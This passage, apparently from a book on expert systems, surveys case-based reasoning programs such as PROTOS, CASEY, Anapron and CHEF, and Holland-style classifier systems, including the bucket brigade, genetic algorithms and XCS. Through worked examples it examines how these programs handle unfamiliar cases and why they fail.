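Suppose a skin-disease program has three stored cases, one each of measles, chickenpox and eczema. Itching and rash type each score 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The temperature score falls steadily to 0 at a difference of 4 degrees, and the duration score falls to 0 at a difference of 50 days. The cases and weights are invented.

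| | Measles case | Chickenpox case | Eczema case | New patient: child | New patient: man |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (weight 2) | 39°C | 38°C | 37°C | 39°C | 37°C |
| Type of rash (weight 4) | Flat spots | Blisters | Dry patches | Flat spots | Dark mole |
| Itching (weight 2) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Days since it began (weight 2) | 4 | 4 | 54 | 4 | 300 |
| Similarity to the child | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.30 | | |
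| Similarity to the man | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.20 | | |

The child matches the measles case on everything except itching, so the score is (2 + 4 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.80. The program reuses the diagnosis of measles and might add a treatment for the itch. If a blood test confirms measles, the program retains the case, and the next child with the same itchy rash will match it perfectly.

The man has a growing mole that could be skin cancer. None of the stored cases is useful for diagnosing him, but one must still be the nearest, and it is the measles case, because neither patient itches and their temperatures are close. A program that always reuses the nearest case will diagnose measles. If it requires a similarity of at least 0.6, it will return no diagnosis for him and still diagnose measles in the child. His score of 0.30 is a sign of a poor match, but it helps only if the program checks or displays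 it.

As with Compton's lists, an unchecked mistake can become a precedent. If the program stores the man as a case of measles, the next patient with the same record will match him at 1.00 and get the same wrong answer. Kolodner warned that a program without feedback might get faster but would repeat its mistakes.

### Tests on hearing disorders and heart failure

Bruce Porter's group at the University of Texas at Austin built PROTOS to diagnose hearing disorders. In *Concept Learning and Heuristic Classification in Weak-Theory Domains*, Porter, Bareiss and Holte (1990) argued that programs that reduce their examples to general rules do badly in fields without a strong theory. PROTOS kept its examples instead, and as a teacher explained its mistakes, it stored links from one diagnosis to another when it was likely to confuse the two.

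Kolodner described how PROTOS used one of these links. It first attributed a patient's hearing loss to age, but the most typical stored case of that kind was a poor match. A link from that case, labelled "notch at 4k", led to another case whose diagnosis was age and noise together. The notch is a dip in hearing at around 4,000 hertz that often follows exposure to loud noise. The new patient had it, so PROTOS followed the link and reached the right diagnosis.

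PROTOS was trained on 200 patients and tested on 26 others. The records covered 24 diagnoses, several with only one or two patients. According to Kolodner, PROTOS was significantly more accurate than programs using more traditional classification methods. But the test set was so small that even a program that got all 26 right could have a true error rate of about 11%. Some of the advantage may also have come from the teacher's explanations rather than from storing cases.

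The test used new patients with familiar kinds of disorder. PROTOS did have a safeguard for one kind of unfamiliar case. If a patient's record included a feature it had no entry for, it asked the user to explain how that feature related to the ones it had, which is more helpful than MYCIN's "unrecognized response".

Phyllis Koton's CASEY, built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, added a case library to an existing program that diagnosed heart failure from a causal model. Kolodner gives the example of a patient, Newman, whose record resembled that of an earlier patient, David. Unlike David, Newman had calcified heart valves and fainted on exertion. CASEY adapted the explanation of David's case to fit Newman. It added the calcification as further evidence of aortic valve disease and the fainting as evidence that the heart was pumping too little blood. It also added mitral valve disease.

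CASEY decided whether the old explanation still held by examining each difference between the new case and the old one, rather than by using an overall similarity score. For example, it checked whether a new finding was another sign of a condition already in the explanation or contradicted it. It adapted the explanation only if it classed all the differences as insignificant. Otherwise it used the causal model to work out the diagnosis from scratch and stored the result.

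Koton (1988), in *Reasoning About Evidence in Causal Explanations*, reported that CASEY, which diagnosed heart patients by adapting stored cases, reached the same solution as its causal model with, on average, about a hundredth of the effort. When no stored case resembled a patient, CASEY fell back on the causal model, so it became slower but no less competent. This protection extended only to illnesses the model covered. Because Koton measured CASEY against that model, the result does not show how it would have handled other illnesses.

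### Pronouncing names with rules and exceptions

Andrew Golding and Paul Rosenbloom used cases to correct rules that were mostly right. Their program, Anapron, pronounced surnames, which often break pronunciation rules because they come from many languages. *Improving Accuracy by Combining Rule-based and Case-based Reasoning* (Golding and Rosenbloom, 1996) explains the method with a small car-insurance program.

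One program has a rule that treats students as attentive drivers. It records each stored client who doesn't fit a rule as an exception to that rule. Smith, a new client, is a 21-year-old male student who lives at the Sigma Chi fraternity house at Stanford. Johnson, a 19-year-old from the same house, is recorded as an exception because he is an inattentive student. The program proposes treating Smith as inattentive too, then tests whether the resemblance is meaningful by turning everything the two clients share into a temporary rule and trying it on the other stored students.

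| Check | Result for Smith and Johnson | Minimum required |
|---|---|---|
| Number of matching entries | 5 | 4 |
| Share of stored students fitting the temporary rule who were inattentive | 3 of 4 (0.75) | 0.66 |
| Chance that the agreement is not luck | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The analogy passes all three checks, so the program overrides the student rule and rates Smith a medium risk instead of a low one. The third figure means that agreement this good would occur by chance about 35% of the time, which is lax, but this was a toy program with 30 stored clients.

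Researchers compared the full Anapron system with three commercial name-pronunciation systems, two versions of NETtalk (a neural network that learned pronunciation from examples) and two people. Golding and Rosenbloom reported that Anapron performed almost as well as the best commercial systems and much better than NETtalk. It was also more accurate than its rules or its cases alone. They had reported in an earlier paper on the same program, *Improving Rule-Based Systems Through Case-Based Reasoning*, that better rules made the case-based part run faster.

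The study comes closer to testing unfamiliar cases than the medical studies do, since no library can hold every surname. But it measured overall accuracy, not accuracy on names unlike any Anapron had stored. The design gives some reason for concern, because the program uses the rule's answer when no stored exception is similar enough. The similarity threshold can therefore prevent a bad analogy but not correct a bad rule. In the insurance example, a 70-year-old student counts as attentive because the rule for students comes before the one for older drivers. Unless the program has a similar exception on file, it will rate her as attentive and give no warning.

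### Features, averages and repairs

Like Compton's lists, a similarity score can flag only differences that are recorded. Suppose the owner of the rusty Chevrolet tells the skin program that the car's flat spots do not itch and appeared four days ago, and leaves the temperature blank. If the program leaves the blank feature out of both sums, as is common, the score is (4 + 2 + 2) / 8, a perfect match with the measles case that no threshold would reject.

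Sometimes the useful feature isn't recorded and has to be calculated from those that are. Kolodner's example is predicting the winner of a battle, which depends more on the ratio between the two armies than on the size of either. If 10,000 defenders face 30,000 attackers, a stored battle of 12,000 against 15,000 is closer in troop numbers than one of 1,000 against 3,000, but the smaller battle has the same ratio and is the better guide. Designers can store the ratio too, but only if they realize it matters.

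Averaging similarity across features can also obscure a crucial difference. If two patients agree on 19 of 20 equally weighted features, their similarity is 0.95, even if the twentieth is the second patient's allergy to the drug that cured the first. The usual diagram of the method, which David Leake drew and *Retrieval, reuse, revision, and retention in case-based reasoning* reproduces, shows the distance from the new problem to the stored one and the distance from the stored solution to the one needed. The method works best when a short distance between problems means a short distance between solutions. In the allergy example, the problems are close but the second patient needs a completely different drug, and the similarity score doesn't reflect this.

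Researchers had partial answers to these objections. PROTOS recorded how important each feature was to each stored case. PATDEX, a German system for diagnosing technical faults, adjusted its weights after each success or failure. CASEY judged every difference between cases separately, which is the best remedy for the allergy problem, though this depended on a causal model. All three systems could change how much a recorded feature counted, but detecting that the record lacked something was harder.

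Reusing a solution can also reintroduce the brittle rules that cases were meant to replace. CHEF, a program that wrote recipes, turned a dish of chicken and snow peas into beef and broccoli by swapping the ingredients, lengthening the cooking time and removing the step for boning the chicken. It then made a strawberry soufflé from a recipe for a vanilla one, but the soufflé did not rise because CHEF's substitution rules did not account for the liquid in the fruit.

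After a fruit soufflé failed, CHEF traced the problem to too much liquid for the leavening, changed the recipe to pour some off, and stored the case under soufflés with fruit. When asked for another fruit soufflé, it retrieved the warning before it started. But it would not retrieve the warning for a soufflé with a large glass of rum in it, which has the same problem but no fruit. CHEF also discovered the failure by running the recipe through its own model of cooking, so it would have missed any mistake that the model left out.

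Kolodner listed among the method's pitfalls that people tend to trust an old case without checking that it fits, but she wrote that designers "can make sure our programs avoid this type of behavior". The three tests don't show whether they did, because none reported how accuracy changed with the distance between a new case and the nearest stored one. Reporting this would have taken little extra work, since the programs compute that distance anyway. Such methods are clearly accurate on ordinary cases, and on a letter-recognition task a simple nearest-case method later beat the classifier systems that John Holland had proposed as another cure for brittleness.

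### Measuring what a library covers

In the 1990s Barry Smyth and his colleagues in Ireland began to measure which problems a case library could solve. They first looked at deleting cases, because a large library is slow to search. Smyth and Keane (1995) warned that deleting cases just to save time could leave a program unable to solve problems it had solved before.

Smyth and McKenna (2000), in *An Efficient and Effective Procedure for Updating a Competence Model*, define a coverage set for each case, containing the problems that the case can solve, and a reachability set, containing the cases that can solve it. Suppose the skin program can solve a problem whenever a stored case has a similarity of at least 0.6. Its measles, chickenpox and eczema cases score no more than 0.35 against one another, so each case's reachability set contains only itself. Deleting any of them would leave the program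 unable to diagnose that disease, whereas deleting one of 50 nearly identical measles cases would not.

Smyth and McKenna combined these local estimates into a prediction for the whole library. In a version from 1998, they sorted cases into groups whose coverage overlaps and estimated the coverage of each group as

1 + number of cases × (1 − average similarity between them)

A group of n cases with average similarity s counts as 1 + n × (1 − s). Fifty measles cases with an average similarity of 0.95 therefore count as 1 + 50 × 0.05 = 3.5, while ten cases with an average similarity of 0.4 count as 1 + 10 × 0.6 = 7. Unlike a simple count, the formula gives designers a reason to collect different cases instead of more of the same.

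Nobody can list all the problems a program will meet, so the method uses the stored cases in their place. This assumes that the library is a representative sample of the problems to come, as lecture slides from the University of Auckland state. The assumption fails for the man with the mole. Every case in the skin library is within reach of some stored case, if only itself, so on this measure the program covers everything, even though the calculation leaves out skin cancer. Later experiments suggested that estimates based on this assumption may be unsuitable while a library is still small.

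Coverage can therefore show a designer where cases are sparse within a field, but not what lies beyond it. It could still have helped to test whether a program fails gradually. A designer can hide each stored case in turn, have the program solve it using the rest, and compare the error rates for cases with many near neighbours and cases with few. This would show how quickly errors increase as cases become more isolated, at least up to the most isolated stored case.

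### Cases for language models

Language models have revived case-based reasoning in a different form. Many systems now search a store of documents or past tasks and add the closest ones to the model's input. In 2025 Huichi Zhou and colleagues described Memento, an agent that keeps its earlier successes and failures as cases and retrieves similar ones when it plans a new task. These systems usually find similar texts by comparing learned numerical representations instead of hand-picked features, and the model adapts the retrieved material to the new problem without written rules.

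The search still returns the nearest item, however distant, unless a threshold prevents it. Hailey Joren and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models of the time often answered wrongly instead of declining when the retrieved text lacked enough information. Newer models may decline more often, but they must still either answer or decline, as the skin program had to with the man's mole.

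## Classifier systems and genetic algorithms

Case-based programs gained new cases as they worked, but people still chose the features and wrote the rules for adapting old solutions. John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, wanted a program to change its own rules. In a 1986 book chapter whose title begins "Escaping Brittleness", he argued that expert systems perform well only in narrow fields and that people have to repair them after even a slight change in the task. Because designers cannot foresee every situation, he reasoned, a program with fixed rules cannot adapt to the ones they missed. He proposed that a program's rules should serve as guesses, which would compete to answer, gain strength when they led to good results, and give way to new rules when they didn't.

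David Goldberg, an engineer who had applied Holland's ideas in his doctoral work at Michigan, used flying to make the same case. A pilot has to take off, navigate, talk to the control tower and land, possibly in weather or with a breakdown he has never met before. Specialists had set the certainty factor of each MYCIN rule beforehand, whereas a program of Holland's kind had to work out from its own results how far to trust each rule.

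### One cycle with numbers

Holland called such a rule a classifier and the whole program a classifier system. The system represents all its information as messages, which are strings of 0s and 1s of a fixed length. A rule's condition is a string of the same length that may also contain the sign #, which matches either digit. The condition 1#1, for example, matches both 101 and 111.

Suppose a classifier system watches a gas pipeline and uses messages of four digits. The first digit is 0 if the message comes from the sensors and 1 if another rule posted it. In a sensor message, the second digit is 1 if more gas is entering than leaving, the third is 1 if the pressure is falling, and the fourth is 1 in winter. The program has four rules, all invented:

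| Rule | Condition | Action | Specificity | Strength | Bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 011# | Post 1100 ("possible leak") | 0.75 | 200 | 15 |
| B | 01## | Post 1000 ("the line is filling") | 0.50 | 240 | 12 |
| C | 110# | Sound the alarm | 0.75 | 160 | 12 |
| D | 1### | Do nothing | 0.25 | 200 | 5 |

Bull's *Learning Classifier Systems* defines specificity as the share of positions that are not #. Strength is the program's running estimate of how useful the rule is. The bid is the product of specificity, strength and a small constant, here 0.1. Holland included specificity because a rule that demands more information is more likely to be relevant to the situation it matches.

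On a summer day the pipe springs a leak and the sensors post 0110. The cycle then runs as follows:

1. A and B match the message. A bids 15 and B bids 12, so A wins although it is the weaker rule.
2. A pays its bid, which lowers its strength to 185, and posts 1100. A winner's payment goes to whichever rule posted the message it matched. This message came from the sensors, so no rule receives the 15.
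3. C and D match 1100. C wins and pays its bid of 12 to A, which rises to 197. C falls to 148.
4. The alarm sounds, the leak is real, and the program receives a reward of 50. It goes to C, the rule that acted, which rises to 198.

In Holland's full design, several rules can win at once, post messages in parallel and split the payments. He named the method the bucket brigade, after a line of people passing buckets to a fire, and described it in a paper in *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Genetic Algorithms and Their Applications* (Grefenstette, 1985). He compared each rule to a middleman who survives only by selling for at least as much as he paid. The program does not have to remember which rules acted earlier, because each payment involves only two neighbouring steps.

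The alarm depended on rule A, which nevertheless ended the cycle 3 points poorer. It benefits only after C has become strong enough to bid more:

| Times the same leak has occurred | Strength of A | Strength of C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 160 |
| 1 | 197 | 198 |
| 3 | 200 | 266 |
| 10 | 264 | 434 |
| 20 | 396 | 560 |
| Eventually | 667 | 667 |

C's strength stops growing at about 667, when its bid equals the reward (0.1 × 0.75 × 667 = 50). In a longer chain, the first increase takes about one more repetition to reach each earlier rule. Holland suggested that a general rule could shorten this delay by staying active throughout a plan, such as going home. It would be active when the reward arrived, and the next time its bid would strengthen the rule that started the plan.

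### Breeding new rules

The bucket brigade only rates the rules a program already has. To create new ones, Holland used a genetic algorithm, a search method he had modelled on natural selection. The program picks parent rules at random, giving strong rules a better chance, and combines parts of them into offspring that replace other rules, usually weak ones. The parents normally stay and compete with their offspring.

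Genetic algorithms rely mainly on crossover, in which two parents swap sections of their strings. Stewart Wilson, a researcher at the Rowland Institute for Science, gave an example using a simulated animal that looks for food among trees. One of its rules is to move east if there is food to the east and a tree to the north-east. Another is the same but requires the tree to be to the south-east. An offspring that takes its north-eastern part from the second rule and its south-eastern part from the first requires neither tree, so it covers more situations. Wilson admitted that he chose the cutting points carefully, whereas the program cuts at random and relies on competition to remove the failures.

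Mutation changes an occasional digit, about one in a thousand in Goldberg's account, mainly to restore a value that has disappeared from the whole population.

A genetic algorithm can search efficiently for good strings. Goldberg used one to set ten compressors on a pipeline, coding the settings as 40 binary digits. The algorithm came close to the known best solution after trying 1,050 strings out of about a trillion. Goldberg chose a problem that engineers could already solve by other methods so he could check the answer.

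### General rules and their exceptions

Holland expected this competition to produce default hierarchies. A default rule is a general one that is often wrong but right often enough to survive. Rule B is an example, because more gas entering than leaving usually means only that the line is filling. A more specific rule, such as A, can take over the cases that B gets wrong. Holland pointed out that this also helps B, which no longer pays for a bid in cases where it would earn little. Exceptions can have their own exceptions, and the hierarchy needs fewer rules than a set with a separate rule for every situation.

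This part of the design was meant to make performance decline gracefully. If an unfamiliar message matches none of the exceptions, a general rule can still give an answer that is better than nothing. *Adaptive Computation*, a retrospective on Holland's work, quotes him as writing that new rules "wait gracefully in the wings" without disturbing what the program already does well. McCarthy's "unless abnormal" had a similar structure, but a person had to supply each abnormality. A classifier system would find its own exceptions, though it would have to make the mistakes first.

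However, the strength of a default rule reflects only how well the rule did on earlier cases. Like a certainty factor, it does not measure how unfamiliar a new case is. If B is the only rule that matches a strange message, B wins and the program acts on it as usual. A low winning bid might have served as a warning, but Holland's design used bids only to choose between rules.

The bidding arithmetic can also undermine the hierarchy. Suppose every correct answer earns 100, and a default rule working alone is right 80% of the time. Its bid settles near 80, its average earnings. An exception rule that is always right settles at a bid of 100 and outbids it. But the default rule then answers only the cases it gets right, so it too earns 100 each time, and its bid climbs towards 100. Its lower specificity makes no lasting difference, because a rule that bids a smaller share of its strength builds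 up more strength. The exception's advantage shrinks to almost nothing, and small fluctuations decide which rule wins. Designers can avoid this problem by counting specificity when the program compares bids but leaving it out of the payment.

### A pipeline and an artificial animal

Goldberg tested a complete classifier system on a simulated gas pipeline and reported the results in Grefenstette's volume. At each step the program received the pressures and flows at both ends, the rate at which the pressure was changing, the temperature, and the time of day and year. It then chose one of four flow rates and whether to report a suspected leak. A separate routine trained it by awarding up to six points for each decision. The program began with random rules. Bull puts their number at 60 and says the program became an effective controller after about 1,000 simulated days.

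With winter and summer conditions but no leaks, the program did better than random choices, and better still when the genetic algorithm created new rules. The difference was larger when leaks were simulated. A version limited to its original rules detected a larger share of the leaks, but only because it raised so many false alarms. Over time, the version that created new rules raised fewer false alarms and detected more leaks.

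Goldberg compared the program only with random choices and with itself, so the test does not show how it would have done against a human operator or an ordinary controller. The test is also weak evidence of how the program would handle unforeseen events, because the leaks occurred during training and the trainer knew about them. A harder test would have been to train the program on a pipeline without leaks, then start the leaks and measure how badly it did at first and how fast it recovered.

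Wilson's artificial animal, which he called an animat, lived on a grid of 18 rows by 58 columns containing trees and food. It could sense only the eight squares around it. Two digits described each square, one for whether it smelled of food and one for whether something blocked the way, so a complete view took 16 digits. The animat had 400 rules for a world with 92 distinct views.

| Animat | Average steps to reach food |
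|---|---|
| Moving at random | About 41 |
| After 8,000 searches | Between 4 and 5 |
| Best possible, with full knowledge of the map | 2.2 |

This is an impressive result for a program that started with no knowledge of food or trees, but Wilson needed several repairs to get it. At first the animat wandered on the way to food, because a long route earned its rules as much strength as a short one. He fixed this by making each rule keep an estimate of its distance from food. He also found that an animat with too few rules for its number of views kept forgetting good moves.

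Without the genetic algorithm, Wilson's animat found food almost as quickly, but its rules stayed narrow. The average rule came into use about once every 270 steps, compared with once every 116 steps with the algorithm. The more general rules that the algorithm produced should have been useful in a new environment, and Wilson expected the animat to do well in somewhat different woods, but he wrote that he had "not yet tested" this. Testing it in increasingly different woods would have shown whether performance dropped gradually.

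If no rule matched what the animat saw, the program made a new rule for that view with a move chosen mostly at random. A bad guess in the woods wastes a few steps, but one in a hospital might kill a patient.

### Twenty thousand letters

*Letter Recognition Using Holland-Style Adaptive Classifiers* (Frey and Slate, 1991) reports a larger and more standard test of classifier systems. Frey and Slate generated 20,000 images of capital letters by randomly distorting characters from 20 fonts, including script and Gothic ones. They described each image with 16 measurements on a scale from 0 to 15, such as the letter's width or how far left its dark pixels lay. The program went through 16,000 of the images five times, creating and discarding rules. On a sixth pass it only discarded rules, and it then had to identify the letters in the other 4,000 images. Since the program was told the right answer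 after every image, it did not need the bucket brigade.

How the measurements were encoded made a large difference. The table gives the results when the program kept its largest sets of rules and made new ones from images it had misidentified.

| How the rules represented and matched a measurement | Letters identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Four binary digits, exact match | 54.7% |
| Gray code (four digits, with neighbouring values differing in only one), exact match | 59.3% |
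| Whole number, exact match | 69.4% |
| Whole number, match within 1 | 80.8% |
| Whole number, match within 2 | 67.3% |

One reason binary digits did badly is that neighbouring values can differ in every digit. In binary, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so the only condition that matches both is ####, which matches every value from 0 to 15. A rule centred on the whole number 7 with a tolerance of 1 covers only 6, 7 and 8. Approximate matching with binary digits might have narrowed the gap, but Frey and Slate did not try it.

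The genetic algorithm helped less than Holland's argument implies. Rules made at random identified at most 53% of the letters. Breeding from random rules raised the best result to 70.4%, while building rules from misidentified examples reached 80.8%. Adding breeding to the example-based method gave the best score, 82.7%. The genetic algorithm was therefore useful mainly for improving rules that came from real cases.

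Frey and Slate suggested trying other methods on the same images, and Fogarty (1992), in *First Nearest Neighbor Classification on Frey and Slate's Letter Recognition Problem*, gave each new image the letter of the nearest stored one. This method gets about one letter in twenty wrong, instead of one in six. It has to keep all 16,000 training images, while Frey and Slate's best system kept 1,190 rules. Even so, the 16 measurements clearly contained far more information than the classifier system used.

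Neither method was tested on unfamiliar material, because the training and test images came from the same 20 fonts. A picture of a number or a Greek letter would have tested the classifier system's limits, since it could only answer with one of the 26 letters or find no matching rule.

### Sudden collapses

Frey and Slate also saw performance drop abruptly, but the cause was inside the program. With some settings, the system worked steadily for a while and then suddenly deteriorated. They concluded that a default hierarchy had lost one or two critical exceptions. The general rules then began to answer cases that the exceptions had handled, made many errors and lost strength, and the program soon discarded many rules that had worked well until then.

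The letters had not changed. An expert system keeps a good rule unless somebody deletes it, so learning had introduced a failure that hand-written programs did not have. By contrast, keeping fewer rules from the start lowered accuracy only gradually. In four separate runs, the example-based system identified 80.8% of the letters when it ended with 1,302 rules, 78.3% with 747, 74.8% with 434 and 70.4% with 242.

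They blamed the collapses on the number of settings that had to be balanced, such as the size of the reward, the bid and a small tax on every rule. They also found that including specificity in the bid did not make the program more accurate. Their alternative replaced strength with two measures, accuracy (how often a rule is right when it matches) and utility (how often it supplies a correct winning answer). The program took its answer from the most accurate matching rule and deleted rules with low utility. This version had one main setting to adjust and reached 81.6%.

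Long chains of rules were the other persistent problem. Grefenstette (1988), in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms*, examined how to divide credit when many rules act before any reward arrives. Liepins and colleagues (1989), in *Alternatives for Classifier System Credit Assignment*, questioned whether the bucket brigade was adequate. In their limited experiments with simple mazes, a variant that also combined rules into larger units did better. By 1989 Wilson and Goldberg had written a critical review of the field that covered both chains and default hierarchies. One source of the difficulty is that rules have to cooperate to earn a reward but compete with the same partners for a place in the next generation. Wilson and Goldberg suggested grouping rules into "corporations" that would reproduce together.

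### Rewarding accurate predictions

Wilson's most influential answer was XCS, a classifier system he published in 1995. It addresses a problem with judging rules by their strength. A rule can be very wrong in one situation and still have high strength because it receives large rewards in another.

Suppose the animat meets two views equally often. Standing still earns 1,000 in the first and nothing in the second, where moving north earns 300. A general rule to stand still in both views earns 500 on average, more than the 300 earned by a specific rule to move north in the second. If the animat always follows the stronger rule, it stands still in both views. It never corrects its mistake in the second view, because the general rule keeps earning 500 on average.

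In XCS each rule predicts the reward it will receive, and the genetic algorithm favours rules whose predictions are accurate, whether the reward is large or small. Bull describes how the program updates a rule after receiving a payoff P:

error ← error + β × (|P − prediction| − error)

prediction ← prediction + β × (P − prediction)

Here β is a small learning rate. The rule for standing still in both views predicts about 500 and is always wrong by about 500, so it counts as inaccurate and seldom breeds. The rule for moving north predicts 300 with no error. XCS also keeps accurate rules about bad choices, such as one predicting that standing still in the second view will earn nothing. With that rule, the program compares 300 with 0 and moves north.

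This design also makes default hierarchies largely unnecessary, since the program no longer favors general rules that are often wrong, but the most general rules that are still accurate. XCS can solve several standard test problems perfectly. In 2015 Ryan Urbanowicz and Jason Moore reported that ExSTraCS, a related system, had solved a puzzle with 135 binary digits. The first seven digits give the position of one of the other 128, and the answer is the digit at that position. Each correct rule therefore specifies only eight digits and has # in the remaining 127 places.

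Bull says that Holland's full system was complex and hard to get working as intended, and credits Wilson's changes for most of the later success. By then, classifier systems had been applied to traffic signals, a steel mill, electricity markets and manoeuvres for simulated fighter aircraft. Many researchers used XCS to find patterns in data, partly because people can read the rules it produces. *Adaptive Computation* presents the bucket brigade as a forerunner of other kinds of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), which it says have become more popular for practical decisions and control.

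### What the designer still had to foresee

A classifier system avoids brittleness when the world changes in a way that its messages can express and its rewards reflect. If patients with appendicitis begin to look different, as they probably did when the Leeds program moved, a program that is given each confirmed diagnosis can adjust its rules without anyone rewriting them. This is an advantage over MYCIN, but when either condition fails, the system depends on its designer's foresight as much as MYCIN did.

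A designer first has to get the coding right. In Goldberg's pipeline, two binary digits represented a pressure between 0 and 2,000, which leaves only four bands. If a small leak does not move any reading into a different band, the messages before and after it are identical, and no amount of training can produce a rule that distinguishes them. Wilson's animat had the same limit. A poisonous berry that smelled like food would have had the same two digits as food, and the animat could at best have learned how good such objects were on average.

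Designing the rewards also takes foresight. Goldberg's trainer could judge each decision because it was part of a simulation in which the leaks were known. The operators of a real pipeline might not find out about a leak for days. The reward also determines what counts as success. If a version of MYCIN were rewarded for eliminating bacteria, it could learn to prescribe tetracycline for cholera and never learn to replace the patient's fluids.

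A preference for general rules can also cause trouble. Suppose XCS trains on a pipeline only in summer, so that the digit for the season is always 0. A rule with # in that position is as accurate as one with 0 and more general, so XCS favors it. In winter the rule still matches and its accuracy rating is still high, even though it was never tested in that season. Compton's lists of familiar values, which covered every item, would have triggered a warning at the first winter message.

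Learning programs can also lose correct rules for rare cases. Frey and Slate's system subtracted one unit of strength from every rule for each image and deleted a rule when its strength ran out. In the setting that kept unused rules longest, a new rule started with 8,000 units, so it disappeared if it gained no strength in its first 8,000 images. If the system learned from patients instead of images of letters, it would usually delete a correct rule about a disease that affects one person in 50,000 before the second case arrived. MYCIN's specialists could write a rule for such a disease from a textbook, and it would still be there years later.
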